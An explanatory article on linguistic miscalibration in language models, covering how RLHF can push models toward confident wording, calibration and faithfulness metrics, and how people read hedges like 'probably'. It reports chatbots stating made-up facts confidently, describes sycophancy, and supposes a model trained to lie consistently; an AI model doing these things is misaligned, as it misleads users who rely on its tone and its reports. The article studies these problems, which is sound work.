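# Linguistic miscalibration: when the certainty in a language model's words does not match what it knows

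## Confidence in words, and the claim that it is a safety risk

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, answer questions in ordinary sentences, which carry signs of how sure the speaker is. Linguistic miscalibration is a mismatch between how certain a model's words sound and how certain they should sound. The first standard for judging this is how often the model is right. Researchers named the problem in 2020 while studying chatbots built for small talk. By 2024, some researchers described it as a safety problem because people had begun to use models to find things out.

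*Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) uses the question "What is the capital of Mauritania?" as an illustration. A model might reply "I'm 100% certain it's Nouakchott," "I'm not sure, maybe it's Nouakchott," or just "It's Nouakchott." All three replies give the same correct answer, but a reader who doesn't already know the capital would probably accept the first without checking and look up the second if the matter was important. The reader's response to the third is harder to predict. People in conversation usually mention it when they are guessing, so many readers would probably take the answer as settled, though a more careful reader might notice that the model hasn't indicated how certain it is.

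Epistemic markers are words or phrases that show how sure the speaker is, such as "I'm 100% certain" and "maybe." A marker that expresses certainty is a strengthener, one that expresses doubt is a weakener, or hedge, and an answer with no marker is a plain statement. These categories are rough, because an answer can sound more confident without a strengthener. For example, "It's Nouakchott, which has been the capital since independence" sounds surer than "It's Nouakchott." *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey of the field, describes a method named LACIE whose designers also count implicit markers, such as supporting detail, backstory or a mention of someone's expertise.

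Reliance means acting on a model's answer without checking it. Experimenters can count reliance because it is a behaviour, whereas trust is an attitude that a person may hold without acting on it. Overreliance means relying on an answer that is wrong.

### How a model comes to sound sure

Given the text so far, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next word or word fragment. The software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the step. The phrase "I'm certain" is generated in the same way as any other words, and nothing in the procedure reserves it for answers to which the model gives a high probability. If the phrase does tend to accompany such answers, that must be a result of training.

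Training starts with pretraining, in which developers fit the model to a very large body of text by having it predict the next word over and over. They then adjust the model so that it is useful in conversation. One central method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model towards answers that people prefer, and around which a broader set of techniques has since grown up, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) recounts. People compare two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. From these choices the developers train a second network, the reward model, which takes in a prompt and an answer and returns a single score. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) gives a simple and common way to connect scores with choices, the Bradley-Terry model of 1952. If the reward model gives answers A and B the scores $r_A$ and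 $r_B$, then

$$P(\text{a person prefers } A \text{ to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

If two answers have equal scores, people should be equally likely to prefer either. They should prefer an answer that leads by one point about 73% of the time, and one that leads by three points about 95% of the time. Developers fit the scores to make the choices people actually made as probable as possible, then train the language model to write answers that score well. The scores reflect whatever the raters liked, including tone. If raters tended to pass over answers that opened with "I'm not sure", the reward model will score such openings lower, whether or not anyone intended that.

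Confident wording matters most when the answer is false. A hallucination is a plausible falsehood that a model states as fact. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) asked three popular chatbots what the letters PGGB stand for. One opened with "Of course!" and gave "Perfect Guard Group Buy". Another named an investment fund that supposedly trades on the New York exchange. The third said the letters could mean different things, then offered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth" as one of the most common meanings. A correct answer would have been the Production Guild of Great Britain. Replying "I don't know", which is called abstention, would at least have misled nobody, but none of the three chatbots did so.

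The Mauritania example is a relatively easy case. Kalai and colleagues point out that models rarely hallucinate about country capitals, because the capitals appear repeatedly in the training text. Models are far more likely to hallucinate about facts that appear once or never, such as an obscure person's birthday.

### What it means for words to be calibrated

Calibration is agreement between stated confidence and how often the speaker is right at that level of confidence. The standard illustration is the weather forecast, which *Introduction to Large Language Models (LLMs) for dementia care and research* also uses: when a calibrated forecaster gives a 30% chance of rain, it should rain on 30% of those days. More generally, for every level of confidence $c$,

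$$P(\text{right} \mid \text{stated confidence} = c) = c$$

One can check this only over many statements. A single wet day after a 30% forecast counts for almost nothing against the forecaster.

Now suppose that a model answers 200 questions and puts either "certain" or "perhaps" on every answer. The numbers here are invented.

| Marker on the answer | Answers | Right | Wrong | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
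| "certain" | 100 | 70 | 30 | 70% |
| "perhaps" | 100 | 40 | 60 | 40% |

The markers are informative, since the "certain" answers are right much more often than the "perhaps" answers, and a reader who can check only half of the answers should check the "perhaps" half. But the overconfidence rate, the share of strongly certain answers that are wrong, is 30%, and few people would use "certain" for something that is wrong that often.

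The 30% overconfidence rate is easily confused with the share of the model's errors that carry a strengthener. The model got 90 answers wrong altogether, and 30 of those contained the word "certain", so that share is a third. Only the overconfidence rate indicates how far to believe the model when it sounds sure. A model that rarely used strengtheners could have a very high overconfidence rate and still attach them to very few of its errors.

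Calculating a calibration score from the table requires assigning a probability to each word. Suppose a reader takes "certain" to mean 95% and "perhaps" to mean 50%. The gaps are then 25 and 10 percentage points, and their average, weighted by the number of answers in each row, is 17.5 points. Researchers call this average the expected calibration error. A reader who takes "perhaps" to mean 40% would find no gap in that row, so the score depends on how people translate the words into numbers, which varies from person to person.

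Calibration is also separate from accuracy. The model in the table is right on 110 of its 200 answers, or 55%. If it had called every answer "slightly more likely than not" to be right, its words would have been close to perfectly calibrated, but they would not have helped a reader decide which answers to check.

### From small talk to safety

The term "linguistic calibration" comes from *Reducing conversational agents' overconfidence through linguistic calibration* (2020), by Mielke, Szlam and colleagues at Johns Hopkins University and Facebook AI Research. They studied BlenderBot, then a leading chatbot for open-ended conversation. In their opening example, the chatbot is asked whether a kilogram of feathers or a kilogram of stone is heavier. It chooses feathers, "because they are heavier than a kilogram of any other material."

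Engineers already called a neural network calibrated if the probability it assigned to its answers matched how often such answers were right. Mielke and colleagues called this probabilistic calibration to distinguish it from linguistic calibration, in which the doubt or confidence a chatbot expresses matches the likelihood that its answer is wrong or right. The difference matters because users never see the internal probabilities. To measure linguistic calibration, the researchers asked BlenderBot trivia questions without giving it reference material, and had people label each answer for correctness and for whether it admitted ignorance, expressed uncertainty or sounded confident.

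They cared about the words because a warning inside the answer reaches the person who needs it, while separate instructions on how to use a chatbot are easy to overlook or forget. They also noted that the version of BlenderBot people had rated most engaging had a minimum answer length, which ruled out a bare "I don't know".

The paper makes an early version of the claim that the problem will last. Mielke and colleagues wrote that handling uncertainty would be a desirable skill even if chatbots answered factual questions perfectly, because some questions have no known answer and others depend on context that a chatbot cannot have. They had modest stakes in mind, though. They considered such chatbots generally unsuitable for anything beyond entertainment and research, and they allowed that a confident mistake might be acceptable or even funny in casual conversation.

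In *Navigating the Grey Area*, Zhou, Jurafsky and Hashimoto (2023) drew on a richer vocabulary from linguistics, where the study of hedges goes back to the 1970s. They argued that a single scale from unsure to sure leaves out a lot. For example, "Wikipedia says it's" gives a source, and "We realize it's" presupposes that what follows is true, while "We believe it's" does not. They grouped all such expressions into strengtheners and weakeners, then studied how models reacted when the expressions appeared in the question rather than the answer. Based on those reactions and on where the phrases occur in training text, they tentatively suggested that models may be imitating how people use these expressions, without any real uncertainty behind them.

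*Relying on the Unreliable*, by Kaitlyn Zhou, Jena Hwang, Xiang Ren and Maarten Sap, first circulated in January 2024 and appeared at a computational linguistics conference that August. It adopted the term "linguistic calibration" but added the reader to the definition, which became the alignment between a model's accuracy and its epistemic markers as users perceive them. This standard differs somewhat from the 2020 one, and other papers use still others. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (2026), for instance, compares a model's words with its internal confidence instead of its accuracy.

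The paper's safety claim appears in its abstract, which refers to "new safety harms", and in section 3.3. In that section, Zhou and colleagues write that the need for linguistic calibration is "emerging as a new harm" as models take a larger part in people's work, and that it "will likely persist even as model performance improves". They add that models will probably still need to express uncertainty and the limits of their knowledge wherever people use them for information. Taken literally, the passage calls the need itself a harm, but the harm presumably lies in models failing to meet it. The difference matters because the harm would shrink as models got better at meeting the need, even if the need persisted.

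### The argument in four premises

Zhou and colleagues do not set out their reasoning as a formal argument. One can reconstruct it like this:

1. The certainty in models' words is a poor guide to whether their answers are right.
2. People act on that certainty, using the answers that sound sure and checking the ones that sound doubtful.
3. Training pushes models towards certainty and away from doubt.
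4. Gaps in models' knowledge will remain as models improve.

Therefore people will keep taking wrong answers for right ones because the answers sound sure, and some of these people will come to harm.

Zhou and colleagues tested whether models' certainty is a good guide by asking nine models multiple-choice questions and comparing the markers in the replies with the correct answers. They studied readers' behaviour with a trivia game in which participants decided whether to use an AI agent's answer or look it up later. To trace the effect of training, they compared models from different training stages, then examined a reward model and the human preference data behind it. They expect the gaps to persist but did not test this.

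The safety argument assumes that people act on the confidence a model expresses. If readers ignored tone and checked everything that mattered, overconfident phrasing would mislead nobody. Readers might also learn from experience to discount a particular model's claims of certainty. Whether overconfidence is a lasting hazard or mostly a problem for new users depends on how well and how quickly they learn this.

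The part about training explains why we shouldn't expect the mismatch to go away by itself, but developers who trained doubt out of a model could try to train it back in.

Lasting gaps in a model's knowledge are not enough to support the conclusion either, because the model can admit them. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* argues that accuracy will never reach 100%, because some real questions are unanswerable, but that hallucinations are not inevitable, because a model can abstain when it is uncertain. The conclusion follows only if the gaps remain and models keep answering confidently despite them.

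The table of invented numbers shows why better accuracy alone might not help. Suppose that a reader accepts every "certain" answer and looks up every "perhaps". With the model in the table, this reader accepts 30 wrong answers out of 200. A newer model gets 160 of the 200 right, up from 110, but labels all 200 "certain". The reader now accepts 40 wrong answers, ten more than before, but avoids the 100 look-ups that the older model required, 40 of which only confirmed that its answer was right. Whether the reader is better off depends on how much harm the extra mistakes do.

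The harm from believing a wrong answer varies enormously. Kalai and colleagues contrast a made-up expansion of the acronym PGGB with a made-up capacity limit for an elevator. Someone who repeats the wrong expansion will at worst be embarrassed, while someone who posts the wrong limit may cause the elevator to be overloaded. Zhou and colleagues would likewise tolerate looser use of certainty in a model meant for entertainment than in the same model doing critical work. The conclusion's claim of harm therefore needs evidence beyond a count of the wrong answers that people believed.

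## Four standards for calibrated language

Researchers who call a model's language calibrated may mean any of four things, and papers often don't distinguish between them. Suppose a model outputs "I'm certain it's Nouakchott."

- By the accuracy standard, "certain" is the right word if the model is almost always correct when it uses it.
- By the faithfulness standard, it is the right word if the model itself is sure, whether or not the answer is true. Researchers call this match between words and intrinsic confidence faithful calibration.
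- By the shared-meaning standard, it is the right word if listeners take "certain" to mean what the model uses it to mean.
- By the reliance standard, it is the right word if it leads people to use correct answers and check wrong ones.

A model can meet one of these standards and fail another, so the claim that models are miscalibrated is hard to assess without knowing which standard the speaker means.

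### Words and accuracy

The case for judging words by accuracy is that someone who asks for the capital of Mauritania wants to know about Mauritania, not about the model. Yeh, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration*, give a practical version of the argument: without well-calibrated signals, people risk relying too heavily on answers that the model has made up. Expected calibration error measures the match at every level of confidence. The overconfidence rate covers only the confident end, where a mistake is most likely to go unchecked:

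$$\text{overconfidence rate} = P(\text{wrong} \mid \text{the answer carries a strengthener})$$

A model that calls every answer "slightly more likely than not" to be right can be well calibrated and still leave a reader badly informed, because it can't separate right answers from wrong ones. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) calls this ability discrimination. Calibration also depends on the questions. A model that always sounds 80% sure is calibrated on a quiz where it gets 80% right and overconfident on a harder quiz.

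Calibrated estimates can still contradict each other. A coherent speaker is never surer that someone was born in 1961 than that they were born in the 1960s. Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026), in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, found that models gave lower confidence to logically easier questions 31% of the time, and that common ways of reducing calibration error did not remove these contradictions. They tested confidence estimates rather than phrases like "I'm certain", but words that track an incoherent estimate will presumably be incoherent too.

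### Words and intrinsic confidence

Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, proposed judging the certainty in a model's words against the model's own uncertainty instead of against the facts. They argue that a model equally likely to give two contradictory answers should not state one of them without hedging.

Their way of estimating intrinsic confidence is to ask the same question again and see whether the answer changes. The model first gives an answer containing a claim $A$. The researchers then sample $K$ more answers to the same question, with $K = 20$ in their experiments, and have a second model judge which of these contradict $A$:

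$$\text{conf}(A) = 1 - \frac{\text{number of resampled answers that contradict } A}{K}$$

If the model answers that someone was born in 1961, and 5 of the 20 further answers give another year, its intrinsic confidence in 1961 is 0.75. The measure counts contradictions rather than mismatches, so answers that differ only in detail don't lower the confidence. For example, a model that alternates between "Hawaii" and "Honolulu, Hawaii" when asked where Barack Obama was born still counts as confident, because the two answers don't conflict.

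The other ingredient is decisiveness, the probability that a reader would give to the claim going only by the response. A response often makes several claims with different degrees of decisiveness. For example, it might state flatly that Barack Obama is a politician, then hedge the year of his birth with "I think". The faithfulness of a response with $N$ claims is

$$F = 1 - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \left|\text{dec}(A_n) - \text{conf}(A_n)\right|$$

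Suppose a reader gives the first claim about Obama a probability of 1 and the second 0.5, while the model's intrinsic confidence is 1 in the first and 0.9 in the second. The gaps are 0 and 0.4, their mean is 0.2, and the response scores 0.8. The response loses points for hedging a claim in which the model's confidence is fairly high, and it would lose just as many for overstating that confidence by the same amount.

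*MetaFaith* (Liu, Yona and colleagues, 2025) adapts the method to longer answers. The 2024 version assumes that every resampled answer makes the same number of claims in the same order, which is reasonable for a short answer such as a birthday but not for a paragraph. *MetaFaith* instead checks each claim against each resampled response as a whole, and counts a response that neither supports nor rules out the claim as half a contradiction. Some later papers, including *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, score whole sentences rather than separate claims.

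Decisiveness has proved harder to measure than confidence. In the 2024 paper, the judge model's confidence scores correlated at 0.97 with scores based on the researchers' own labels. Its decisiveness scores also seemed to agree with a survey of how people read hedges. But when Liu and colleagues tested the same decisiveness set-up on 300 answers with hedges written in, its scores correlated at only 0.21 with human ratings. Their revised set-up reached 0.67, though its score for any single answer could still be well off.

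The main argument for faithfulness is that a model could achieve it. To match its words to its accuracy, a model has to tell which of its claims are false, and Yona and colleagues point out that models are worst at this where a warning would be most useful. A model that cannot tell would have to hedge everything equally. A faithful hedge only has to reflect how firmly the model leans towards an answer, which is a fact about the model and so is available in principle. In their 2026 paper, Yona and colleagues compare a faithful model to a doctor whom patients trust for separating diagnoses from hypotheses rather than for knowing everything.

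I think the doctor comparison flatters the measure, though not the idea.

A patient takes a doctor's confidence as a sign that the diagnosis is probably right, but high intrinsic confidence shows only that the model keeps giving the same answer. The estimate of intrinsic confidence also depends on the method. Liu and colleagues tried other methods but left them out of their main experiments because the resulting estimates agreed poorly with decisiveness. Leaving them out probably makes the models look somewhat more faithful than another choice would have.

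Faithfulness and accuracy are connected through intrinsic confidence. If a model's words match its intrinsic confidence, and the answers it is 70% confident in are right 70% of the time, its words match its accuracy too. If its intrinsic confidence runs too high, faithful words will be overconfident, and extra hedging would make them more accurate but less faithful. Across 16 models, Liu and colleagues correlated faithfulness with two measures of the error in intrinsic confidence. Nearly all the correlations pointed towards a trade-off, but about half were weaker than 0.25 and the largest was 0.66. Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, call the trade-off inherent, though their own training method improved both faithfulness and accuracy for some models.

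Faithfulness is most useful to developers. A low score means the model's wording does not express its internal uncertainty, and a developer can try to fix that without teaching the model any new facts.

### Why the cMFG score uses bins

Averaging the faithfulness of a model's responses over a set of questions gives a score that depends heavily on how hard the questions are. For example, a model that never hedges always has a decisiveness of 1, so the faithfulness of each answer equals the model's intrinsic confidence in it. If that confidence is 0.9 on nine tenths of the questions and 0.3 on the rest, the model scores 0.84. On a harder set, with half the questions at each level, it scores 0.60, although it still never hedges.

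Yona and colleagues therefore introduced conditional mean faithful generation, or cMFG. They sort the answers into ten equal bins by intrinsic confidence, average the faithfulness within each bin, and then average over the bins, so that a bin with five answers counts as much as one with five hundred. In symbols,

$$\text{cMFG} = \mathbb{E}_{v \sim U[0,1]}\left[\,\mathbb{E}[F \mid \text{conf} = v]\,\right]$$

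For the model that never hedges, $F = v$, and the average of $v$ between 0 and 1 is 0.5. This score serves as the baseline because a model can get it without matching its language to its confidence. The 2024 paper adds that a random level of decisiveness also gives 0.5. This is true of a model that flips a coin between complete certainty and complete doubt, but one that chooses uniformly at random between 0 and 1 would score about 0.67.

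The score becomes unreliable when a model's confidence covers only part of the scale. Liu and colleagues report scores of 0.10 to 0.17 after applying one existing calibration method, and conclude that it badly harmed faithfulness. But if all ten bins contained answers, even the worst wording could hardly score below 0.2, because when confidence is near the middle of the scale, the wording can't be off by much more than half the scale. Some of the drop probably came from empty bins or a narrow range of confidence. *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) notes that narrow ranges are common in models that reason at length before answering, and proposes a variant, cMFG\*, which weights each bin by its width.

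### Words and listeners

Decisiveness is defined by what a reader would conclude, so the faithfulness formula assumes a typical reader. The shared-meaning standard tests that assumption separately. A direct measure is the gap between a model's confidence when it uses a phrase and the probability listeners infer from that phrase, along with how much listeners' interpretations differ.

Yeh and colleagues argue that a single number for each statement hides the differences between readers. They describe readers' estimates with a Beta distribution, a curve over the numbers from 0 to 1 with parameters $\alpha$ and $\beta$. Its mean, $\alpha/(\alpha+\beta)$, is the average estimate, and its concentration, $\alpha+\beta$, shows how closely readers agree. Beta(24, 6) and Beta(0.8, 0.2) both have a mean of 0.8, but their standard deviations are about 0.07 and 0.28. In the second, many readers' estimates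 are near 1 and some are near 0. A phrase with that distribution could be calibrated on average and still mislead a large share of its readers.

Yeh and colleagues use "faithfulness" differently, to mean how little the truth would surprise readers given what the wording led them to expect. If a model is sincerely confident in a false statement and readers all believe it, the statement does badly on this measure but could be perfectly faithful by the 2024 definition.

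The shared-meaning standard is mainly useful for choosing phrases. It can't show that an answer is true, or even that the model is sure of the answer, but listeners couldn't learn either fact from the model's words without this standard.

### Words and reliance

*REL-A.I.* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) argues that calibrated words are not enough, because safety depends on what people do after reading them. People can rely to different degrees on two models whose words are equally well calibrated, for example because one opens with a friendly greeting. The paper therefore measures the reliance rate, the share of cases in which people use an answer that carries a given phrase. Judging whether that reliance is appropriate also requires knowing which answers were right, which gives two error rates: how often people rely on wrong answers and how often they check right ones.

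How much people ought to rely on an answer depends on the stakes. Suppose that relying on a right answer gains $G$, relying on a wrong one costs $L$, and looking the answer up gains nothing. If the answer is right with probability $p$, relying on it pays off when

$$p > \frac{L}{G + L}$$

If a mistake does as much harm as a right answer does good, it makes sense to rely on any answer that is more likely right than wrong. If a mistake does nine times as much harm, it makes sense to rely only on answers that are more than 90% likely to be right. An accurate "probably" could therefore be enough reason to use an answer in a pub quiz, but not to take a medicine without checking first.

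This standard comes closest to measuring harm, so it is the natural choice for testing a product before release. However, it evaluates a model together with a particular group of users, so the results may not apply to other people or tasks. It also doesn't require honesty. If users accepted too many answers marked "probably", a developer could correct this by making the model sound more doubtful than it is.

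### Six answers in two wordings

The invented example below shows how much accuracy and faithfulness can differ. A model gives six answers, and readers take "certain" to mean 95% and "perhaps" to mean 50%. Each answer is worded twice, once to match the model's intrinsic confidence and once to match whether the answer is correct. Each gap is the difference between the readers' estimate and the intrinsic confidence.

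| Subject of the answer | Right? | Intrinsic confidence | Wording by confidence | Gap | Wording by truth | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A capital city | Yes | 1.00 | "certain" | 0.05 | "certain" | 0.05 |
| A popular myth | No | 1.00 | "certain" | 0.05 | "perhaps" | 0.50 |
| Who said a famous line | No | 0.95 | "certain" | 0.00 | "perhaps" | 0.45 |
| A minor politician's birthday | No | 0.50 | "perhaps" | 0.00 | "perhaps" | 0.00 |
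| The producer of a film | Yes | 0.45 | "perhaps" | 0.05 | "certain" | 0.50 |
| The length of a TV series | Yes | 0.55 | "perhaps" | 0.05 | "certain" | 0.40 |

The wording by confidence has a mean faithfulness of 0.97, which is close to perfect, but two of its three "certain" answers are wrong, an overconfidence rate of 67%. The wording by truth has an overconfidence rate of zero and a mean faithfulness of only 0.68. (A full calibration score would still count against its "perhaps" answers, since none of them is right, but six answers are far too few for such a score.)

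A reader who accepts every "certain" and looks up every "perhaps" believes nothing false when the wording is chosen by truth, and all three look-ups catch an error. When the wording is chosen by confidence, the same reader believes the myth and the misattributed line, and two of the three look-ups are for answers that were right. But the model has no obvious way to choose its wording by truth, because its intrinsic confidence does not distinguish the myth from the capital city.

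The results also depend on the readers. If they took "perhaps" to mean 80%, the gap for the politician's birthday would rise from 0 to 0.30 without any change in the model. If they were in a hurry and accepted the "perhaps" answers too, they would accept all three errors, and the wording by truth would fail the reliance standard.

### Hard cases

A model can be consistently and sincerely sure of a falsehood. Yona and colleagues used this case in 2024 to argue against relying on calibration alone. They imagined a model that has absorbed false claims from conspiracy channels and is very confident in one of them. Calibration might require it to say "I think so, but I'm really not sure", which would misrepresent its actual confidence. In 2026 Yona and colleagues called such errors "honest mistakes" and accepted that only more knowledge can remove them. This seems right as an account of honesty,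 but it leaves a serious safety problem, because even a perfectly faithful model would give the reader a false answer in a confident tone.

*A model that says "probably" of everything and is right 70% of the time.* If readers take "probably" to mean 70%, its words are perfectly calibrated and don't help anyone decide what to check. It has no overconfidence rate, because it never uses a strengthener. Advocates of faithfulness regard uniform hedging as a reason to look beyond calibration, yet cMFG is surprisingly kind to it. A model that always speaks with decisiveness $d$, and whose confidence covers the whole scale, scores

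$$1 - \int_0^1 |d - v|\,dv = 1 - \frac{d^2 + (1-d)^2}{2}$$

This gives 0.71 for a constant "probably" at $d = 0.7$, and 0.75 for a constant "fifty-fifty". The highest model score in the 2024 paper was 0.70. A score somewhat above 0.5 is therefore weak evidence that a model's hedges follow its confidence. It helps to also report the correlation between decisiveness and confidence, as Liu and colleagues do, because a model that always hedges the same way cannot show one.

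A model might use "perhaps" only when it is 90% sure. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* tests for private codes like this by averaging a model's confidence over the sentences in which each marker appears. The "perhaps" is informative to anyone who has learned the code, including a program that processes the answers. Ordinary readers who take "perhaps" to mean 50% will look up many answers that they could have used without checking. Each such answer scores 0.6 by the 2024 formula because the model and its readers give the word different meanings, even though the model uses it consistently. Replacing "perhaps" with another word could be enough to fix this.

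*A plain statement.* "It's Nouakchott" contains no strengthener, so a strict overconfidence rate leaves it out. A developer could then lower the rate by deleting "I'm certain" from wrong answers, even if readers believed them as readily as before. The faithfulness measure avoids this problem because a judge gives an unhedged claim a decisiveness close to 1. In *REL-A.I.*, Zhou and colleagues left plain statements out of their experiments on the grounds that people rarely override them. That is a good reason to treat plain statements as confident when judging how a model's words affect people, and to report their error rate alongside that of answers with strengtheners.

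### Lying, hallucination, sycophancy and abstention

Lying usually means asserting something one believes to be false to make someone else believe it. Miscalibration requires neither the belief nor the intention. A model can sound too sure because its training text did. Faithfulness comes closer to honesty, since it compares what a model says with something inside the model, but resampling can't detect a consistent lie. A model trained to give the same false answer every time would get a high score for intrinsic confidence, just like a model that had made a sincere mistake. Some evidence suggests that lies and sincere mistakes differ in practice. Yona and colleagues cite 2025 experiments by Joglekar and others, in which models learned to confess to intentional safety violations but not to hallucinations.

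Unlike a hallucination, which is always false, miscalibrated words can accompany a true answer, as when a model that knows the capital of Mauritania perfectly well says "perhaps it's Nouakchott". Yona and colleagues (2026) propose counting only confident errors as hallucinations. A wrong answer with a suitable hedge would then be a hypothesis for the reader to check. This fits the way people use hedges, but a model could then reduce its hallucinations without getting more answers right, so one should measure its accuracy separately.

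Sycophancy is a tendency to tell users what they want to hear, for instance by abandoning a correct answer when the user objects. A test for it changes the user's stated opinion and checks whether the answer, or the confidence in it, changes too. Calibration tests don't vary the user's opinion. A sycophantic model might express suitable doubt while agreeing with a user's mistake, and a model might be overconfident even if it ignored users' opinions entirely. Sycophancy and miscalibration overlap when a model sounds certain because the user did.

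A model that abstains avoids giving a misleading answer but also withholds any right answers it would have given. If a model is right on 60% of a group of questions and can't tell which, abstaining on the whole group prevents errors on 40% of them but loses the correct answers to the rest. Yona and colleagues simulated a well-calibrated model with a 25% error rate and a typical ability, among published methods, to separate right answers from wrong ones. To reduce its errors to 5%, it had to discard 52% of its correct answers. Hedging would have kept those answers available. Abstention also makes faithfulness harder to score, because a response that makes no claim has no decisiveness to measure. The 2024 paper excluded such responses, which rose from 1% of the total under ordinary instructions to 10% when the researchers told models to hedge if uncertain.

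## What "probably" and "I think" mean to different listeners

People disagreed about what hedges meant long before language models existed. In March 1951 the CIA's Office of National Estimates reported that an attack on Yugoslavia that year was "a serious possibility". A few days later, the head of the State Department's policy planning staff asked what odds that meant. Sherman Kent, in *Words of Estimative Probability*, recalls answering about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. The official was surprised, because he and his colleagues had assumed much lower odds. Kent then asked the board members who had agreed on the wording what odds they had meant, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

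Kent tried to standardize the vocabulary by giving odds for eleven phrases, but decided that the evidence behind intelligence estimates could not support such fine distinctions. He settled on five: "almost certain" meant 93%, give or take 6 points, "probable" meant 75%, "chances about even" 50%, "probably not" 30%, and "almost certainly not" 7%. The CIA never made the scheme compulsory. Some of his colleagues, whom he called the "poets", complained that it gave language a false precision. They also argued that many readers read too loosely to notice an exact meaning, and Kent conceded the point. A CIA survey that David Wark reported in *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions* found general agreement on "probable" and a few equivalents, but much disagreement about the rest.

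### How far people differ

*Processing Linguistic Probabilities* (Budescu and Wallsten, 1995) reviews several ways psychologists have since measured the disagreement. The simplest is to ask someone for the lowest and highest probabilities a phrase could cover. The typical range was about 10 percentage points for "almost certain" and more than 50 for "possible", so some phrases are vague even to one person.

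People also differ from each other. When experimenters asked people to put a number on the same phrase more than once, the answers varied far more between people than between one person's own answers. Jaffe-Katz, Budescu and Wallsten draw the same conclusion from the few studies that could separate the two kinds of variation. In an extreme case, *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) reports that people use and understand "possible" to mean anything from 17% to 89%, with an average of 42%. People agree most on phrases near the ends of the scale, such as "almost certain", and on phrases for the exact middle, such as "even odds".

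A single number or range still hides part of what a phrase means, because some probabilities fit it better than others. Budescu and Wallsten therefore describe a phrase by a membership function $\mu(p)$, which runs from 0 for a probability that doesn't fit at all to 1 for a perfect example. A phrase's centre is then the average of the probabilities, weighted by how well each one fits:

$$W = \frac{\sum_p p\,\mu(p)}{\sum_p \mu(p)}$$

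For example, if "probably" fits 70% and 80% perfectly, fits 60% and 90% half as well, and fits nothing else, its centre is 75%. These functions differ between people in shape as well as position. In one experiment, 44% of people judged that "very good chance" fitted better and better as the probability approached 100%, while another 44% judged that it fitted best at a lower probability and fitted near-certainty poorly.

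People are less consistent when they choose the words themselves. Twenty people asked to describe 11 probabilities, each shown as a spinner, used 111 different phrases. In about half of the cases, the probability a phrase stood for varied more within one person's answers than between people.

What a probability word means also depends on the event it describes. The US National Weather Service defined "chance" in rain forecasts as 30% to 50%, and its forecasters used the word that way at work. But when experimenters asked forecasters about medical events, they took "chance" to mean 39% on average for a twisted ankle being sprained rather than broken, and 18% for life-threatening effects from a flu shot. Budescu and Wallsten conclude that nobody can legislate the meanings of such words.

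### What models take the words to mean

In February 2026 Mayank Kejriwal, of the University of Southern California, described the same problem between people and chatbots in an article that Stuff republished. He wrote that a model might use "likely" to mean an 80% probability when a human reader assumes about 65%. *An Evaluation of Estimative Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (Tang, Shen and Kejriwal, 2024) is the preprint that first reported the research behind the article.

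Tang and colleagues tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4, two small Llama 2 models and ERNIE-4.0, which Baidu trained mostly on Chinese text. They put 17 expressions, from "almost certain" to "almost no chance", into sentences such as "They will probably launch before us" and asked each model for the probability that the launch would come first. They compared the answers with an existing survey of 123 people. GPT-3.5 differed significantly from the survey on 11 of the 17 expressions and GPT-4 on 12. GPT-4's median was 15 points from the human median for "likely" and 10 points for "probable" and "unlikely", but the medians matched exactly for "almost certain", "highly likely" and "about even". Marc Ballon reports 13 mismatches out of 17 in *When "Probably" Isn't Enough*, an account of the later journal version from the researchers' institute.

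The human and model spreads are not quite comparable, because the human figures vary between people, while a model's vary across 15 different sentences. A model's answer can also reflect its prior estimate of how likely the event in the sentence is. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic, 2026) cites earlier work by Belem and others, in which models gave the same phrase a higher probability when it came with a statement they treated as true. People showed this bias too, but much less.

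When Tang and colleagues switched the prompt from English to Chinese, the median estimate for "we doubt" shifted the most, by 40 points for GPT-4 and 65 points for GPT-3.5. Some of this may come from translation, since the usual Chinese verb for "doubt" can also mean "suspect", which implies that a statement is probably true. The estimates for "highly likely" and "very good chance" shifted by 10 to 15 points. ERNIE-4.0, prompted in Chinese, differed significantly from the English-speaking respondents on 12 expressions.

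The finding about gender is weaker than the popular article suggests. Kejriwal wrote there that changing "he" to "she" often made a model's estimates more rigid. In the preprint, estimates did not differ significantly between the two pronouns. They varied less with either pronoun than with neutral prompts, and sometimes the model repeated a single number. Ballon also reports that using a gendered pronoun mattered, but not which one. Even this may overstate the pronoun's role, because the gendered prompts were mostly about routines such as taking the bus to work, while the neutral prompts were about launches and film festivals.

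Newer models come closer to human readings, at least for words shown without context. Petridis and colleagues asked 19 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, to assign numbers to 11 expressions, and compared the results with averages from 20 older studies of people. The models ranked the expressions in the same order as people and matched them on "impossible", "even chance" and "certain", but gave somewhat higher numbers for most of the others. "Possible" averaged about 51%, against 37% for people. The models' numbers for "likely" and "unlikely" added up to about 96, against 85 for people, an average difference of roughly five points per word.

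If a model uses "likely" for an 80% chance and its reader takes the word to mean 65%, the reader ends up less confident than the model's estimate warrants. As Petridis and colleagues point out, the same downward shift gives false reassurance when the outcome is bad. For example, a patient who reads that side effects are "unlikely" will imagine a lower risk than the one the model uses the word for.

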